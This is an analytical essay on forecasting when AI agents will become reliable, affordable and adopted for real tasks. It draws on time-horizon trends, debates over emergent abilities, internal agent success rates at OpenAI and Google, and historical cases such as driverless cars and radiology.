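Finally, the agent needs the context, tools and permission to do the job. Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had not taken over email, since most emails take less than an hour to write and AI systems could already do one-hour tasks. Missing context is probably part of the answer, because the writer usually knows the recipient and what they agreed last week. Benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained, but Timothy Lee's newsletter, *Understanding AI*, observes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, and that their goals can change along the way.

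These conditions partly depend on each other. Suppose an insurer needs 95% success on claims that each take a person one hour. The best agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours on such claims, but if its success falls with task length as GPT-5's does, its 95% time horizon is only about seven minutes. The insurer would have to wait for just over three doublings, or 14 months at 131 days each.

If the first agent that reliable costs $40 per claim and the insurer can pay $10, the price has to fall fourfold. With prices falling fivefold per year, that takes another ten months, which moves the date to month 24. The second wait starts only when the first ends, because the price of a capability can't start falling until somebody offers it.

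The insurer also needs 18 months to connect the agent to its files and satisfy the regulator. This causes no delay if it starts now, but if it waits until an agent has been shown to work in month 14, it cannot launch until month 32. The required reliability matters just as much, because the first step alone takes another year if the insurer needs 99% success.

### Feasibility and adoption

Even then, month 24 or 32 is only when the insurer could start using the agent. Adoption can come years later if staff distrust the agent, existing contracts have not yet ended, or nobody wants to be liable for its mistakes.

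Adoption can also come before the tools are reliable, because people use unreliable tools when they can check the results. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Agents still failed on more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Someone who expected researchers to use agents all day only once agents could do this work alone would have predicted that use much too late. However, list prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, and few employers have staff as keen on AI.

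Across the economy, adoption looks much slower. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, writes that agents' abilities have grown exponentially while the wider economy seems almost unchanged. He and his co-authors argue that economic transformation depends on two thresholds, one for competence at individual skills such as coding and one for coordination, the ability of agents to work together inside organisations. Most benchmarks don't measure coordination. If they are right, a forecaster who tracks only the usual benchmarks will misjudge when the large economic effects arrive.

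### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Researchers have studied the gap between average performance and performance on particular tasks most closely in language models. A model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls so smoothly as compute grows that developers can forecast it before training. But *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, pointed out that particular abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. A developer could therefore be confident that a larger model would be better overall without knowing which new abilities it would have.

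*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects many examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, in which scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size and then rose well above chance. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted no improvement.

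Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a task has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, then

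probability of a fully correct answer = q^L

The table shows a 20-step task for models whose error rate per step halves with each generation.

| Generation | Error rate per step | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate falls at a steady compound rate, but the last column stays near zero for two generations and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden jumps in GPT-3's scores became smooth curves. Wei and colleagues had already found that on some tasks a model's loss was improving while its score was still at chance.

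The criticism helps forecasters, who can track the error rate per step and convert it into a success rate for the whole task. But the sudden change is still real for most buyers. An insurer has little use for an agent that gets 18 of the 20 steps in a claim right. The conversion is also sensitive to small errors in the forecast. For a 20-step task, a forecaster who expects an error rate of 5% when it turns out to be 2.5% predicts 36% success instead of 60%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are.

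According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, and the prediction was close. On another task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Owen (2024), of Epoch AI, measured the accuracy more broadly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts missed the average score on the harder BIG-Bench tasks by 6 percentage points on average, and scores on individual tasks by 18. At fourfold growth a year, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, which is a normal lead time for a product. An 18-point error is more than half the gap between 80% success and 50%, which is useless for many applications. The single-task forecasts still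 beat guessing, so they are worth making if they come with a wide range.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores of agents, which use tools and take many more steps. They first predicted a general measure of ability from release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, six points lower. This is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but developers were working hard to raise scores on this benchmark, and a claims department has no similar series of past scores to extrapolate.

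### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have recently published something closer to such a series, from their own research staff. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long the task in each coding-agent session would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out sessions with an unclear outcome. In the six months to July 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

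Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Success depends strongly on the kind of work, though the categories below overlap. The first, second, fourth and last two rows come from OpenAI or from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

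| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building training and test environments | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

A single success rate for "research tasks" would therefore have led the team that monitors training runs to wait and the team that writes serving code to go ahead.

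*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compares these records with the benchmark trend. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from the capability index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long.

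Part of the gap was expected, because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. Dividing by ten leaves an unexplained gap of 3.3- to 4.1-fold, or about two doublings. The 33-fold figure also relies on an extrapolated benchmark time horizon of almost nine hours at 80% success, well beyond the three to four hours that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 16 minutes on real work are 12 to 15 times shorter than that measurement. Newer models would probably do better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, so the true gap may lie between this range and 33-fold.

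A constant gap would only delay each milestone. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (log₂ 33). If performance on real work doubles as fast as performance on the benchmark, it will reach today's benchmark level in 20 months if the doubling time is four months, or in 35 months if it is seven. A planner could then keep the trend line and set every date two or three years later.

Naam disputes exactly this assumption, since he finds that the gap is widening at 80% success. OpenAI's two published pairs of success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula to them, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these time horizons:

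| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real-work tasks that AI could complete with 50% success grew about as fast as it did on the benchmarks. The length at 80% success barely grew, because success rates rose quickly on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. With a doubling time of 19 months, closing a 33-fold gap would take eight years. Naam and his opponents can therefore both cite the same four percentages as support.

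But the 80% row is sensitive to small errors in the success rate. If the true success rate on the longer tasks in March was 15% instead of 13%, the March figure falls to six minutes and the doubling time to about four and a half months. If it was 11%, the March figure rises to 22 minutes, which would mean performance at 80% got worse. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned what agents are good at. The data establish a large gap but can't yet show how fast it is growing.

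METR's study of Anthropic points to faster progress, but the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, so the study does not contradict the low success rates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is closer to Naam's view. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of it.

### Late and early applications

Past applications give some idea of which tasks lag behind the trend and which run ahead of it. Driverless cars are the best-known example of a task that lagged. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023, notes that driverless cars were far behind schedule despite astounding progress. Vehicles had driven themselves through a mock city in a US government contest sixteen years earlier. By 2023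 Waymo and Cruise had covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but a Cruise car had just driven into wet concrete. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi business, while Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities.

The essay attributes the delay to the order in which the problems appear. Engineers can't learn how a car reacts to windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and the car won't meet many fire crews until it can deal with rubbish. Each solved problem reveals a rarer one, so estimates of the remaining work grow as engineers make progress. Nobody seems to have foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

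Safety also takes a long time to prove. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well, a company needs n miles without a death, where

n = ln 20 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, published this calculation in 2016. A few million miles show that a car can drive, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

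In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar forecast about radiology. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and hire them. Reading scans is only part of their job. They also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The evidence that AI can do even the medical reasoning is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. R&D World describes a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, which found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

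AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected this in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think did it in July 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points by solving five of the six problems. Contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem, so this was roughly 80% success on 90-minute tasks. GPT-5, released a month later, had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first suite of software tasks. By this comparison, mathematics was almost two doublings, or about eight months, ahead of software, although the Olympiad systems were experimental and may have used far more computation.

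Research mathematics followed quickly. By February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had built Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof, checks it, and revises it or starts again. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, which most researchers had expected to take decades longer.

Large code migrations, in which programmers rewrite old software in a new language, also arrived sooner than time horizons would suggest. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's agents are helping to move C and C++ programs to Rust, including one project of more than 800,000 lines. An engineer converting 200 lines a day would need about 32,000 hours for that project. If time horizons double every 131 days, someone who treated the project as a single task would have expected it four years after the time horizon reached 12 hours. But a migration can be split into thousands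 of small pieces, and engineers can check each one against the old program. Engineers still have a large role. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* describes rigorous automatic and manual audits, testing by emulation, and verification before any of the code is used.

### Cheap checks and costly errors

In each of the early applications, someone can check the result before it does any harm. A wrong proof wastes some of a mathematician's time, whereas a wrong turn by a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian. According to Newsroom America, checkable problems also suit reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

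The value of a check can be worked out. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and an agent does it for $5 with 80% success. If a $10 check catches every failure, and a person then redoes the failed tasks, the average cost is

5 + 10 + 0.2 × 100 = $35

The agent is worth using today. Now suppose no check exists and each failure causes $10,000 of damage that a person would have avoided. The average cost is

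5 + 0.2 × 10,000 = $2,005

The agent breaks even only once its failure rate falls below 0.95%. On GPT-5's curve, going from 80% to 99.05% success on tasks of the same length takes 5.7 doublings, or about two years at 131 days each. Two applications that need the same ability can therefore become feasible two years apart only because one is cheap to check.

Four cases chosen after the fact can't prove a rule, and automatic checking is clearly only part of the explanation. Image generators spread early although no program can decide whether a picture is good. Users can judge a picture in a second and lose nothing by discarding a bad one. Serving code in OpenAI's records is harder to explain. Programmers can test it automatically, yet agents succeed at it only 25% of the time, compared with 69% for communication. The tasks may differ in length, and code that serves millions of users has to fit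 a large system that the agent knows poorly. An agent's knowledge of the surrounding system seems to matter as much as whether its work can be checked.

Simple measures of a task's size don't predict success well either. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price showed no correlation with a model's success rate, although price should reflect the hours of work. METR's researcher did not know why. A team that wants to predict when its own application will become feasible will usually learn more by running current agents on 50 of its real cases and recording why they fail. Ordinary software work can fix failures caused by missing files or permissions, but fixing failures of perception or judgement requires better models.

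### Erdil's objection to lists of today's abilities

Testing current agents, however, reveals little about tasks that no system can yet do. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters who start from current abilities repeatedly fail to predict later ones. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only follow rules specified by a programmer, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Later writers described AI as cheap prediction, just before systems that generate text and images became dominant. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

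Erdil accepts that trends work well for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For other tasks, he reasons from the human brain, which shows how much computation is sufficient. He estimates that developers already have enough compute to run and train a comparable system, and enough data for most tasks, but lack a good enough algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take a total of between 10³⁰ operations, his upper limit for the computation already spent, and 10⁴⁵, with each power of ten equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to account for doubts about the model, but then argues that the true figure is significantly higher.

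The calculation is speculative because its answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. It doesn't give a date for any single application, but it is more useful for predicting the order in which applications will arrive. Evolution has had a very long time to refine vision and movement but hardly any to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected AI to catch up with people sooner in science than in physical work. The Olympiad result came four months later, and AI systems are still bad at physical tasks such as making coffee.

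The main target of the essay is Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his formula, which multiplies four numbers, next to those of Aghion and Bunel, who used the same formula that year:

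| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Erdil calls Acemoglu's result reasonable if AI amounts to better versions of existing language models. He objects that the share of tasks exposed to AI will not stay at 20%, because AI will learn to do many tasks it can't do at all now, and that most of the economic gains will come from those tasks.

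Acemoglu has good reasons for his caution. He took his inputs from published measurements where he could, and he limited the forecast to ten years, which limits how much firms can reorganise. He also argued that the early studies covered easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success, and that later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and lack such measures. A similar pattern appeared in OpenAI's and METR's data two years later. His forecast runs to 2034, so nobody can score it yet, but AI had no large effect on output by 2026.

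Even so, his first number is probably too low, because the list of things only people can do has kept shrinking, even inside OpenAI. Researchers there credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Infobae, one of them credited the company's coding agent with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November.

But more feasible tasks alone would not overturn Acemoglu's conclusion. If AI could do every task in the economy and his other three numbers stayed the same, the gain would be 3.3% over ten years, still less than half of Aghion and Bunel's figure. The rest of the difference comes from how many tasks are worth automating and how much each one saves. A 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues also varies these two factors. Its three scenarios give gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030, with firms using AI for an affected task in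 20% of cases in the lowest scenario and 60% in the highest.
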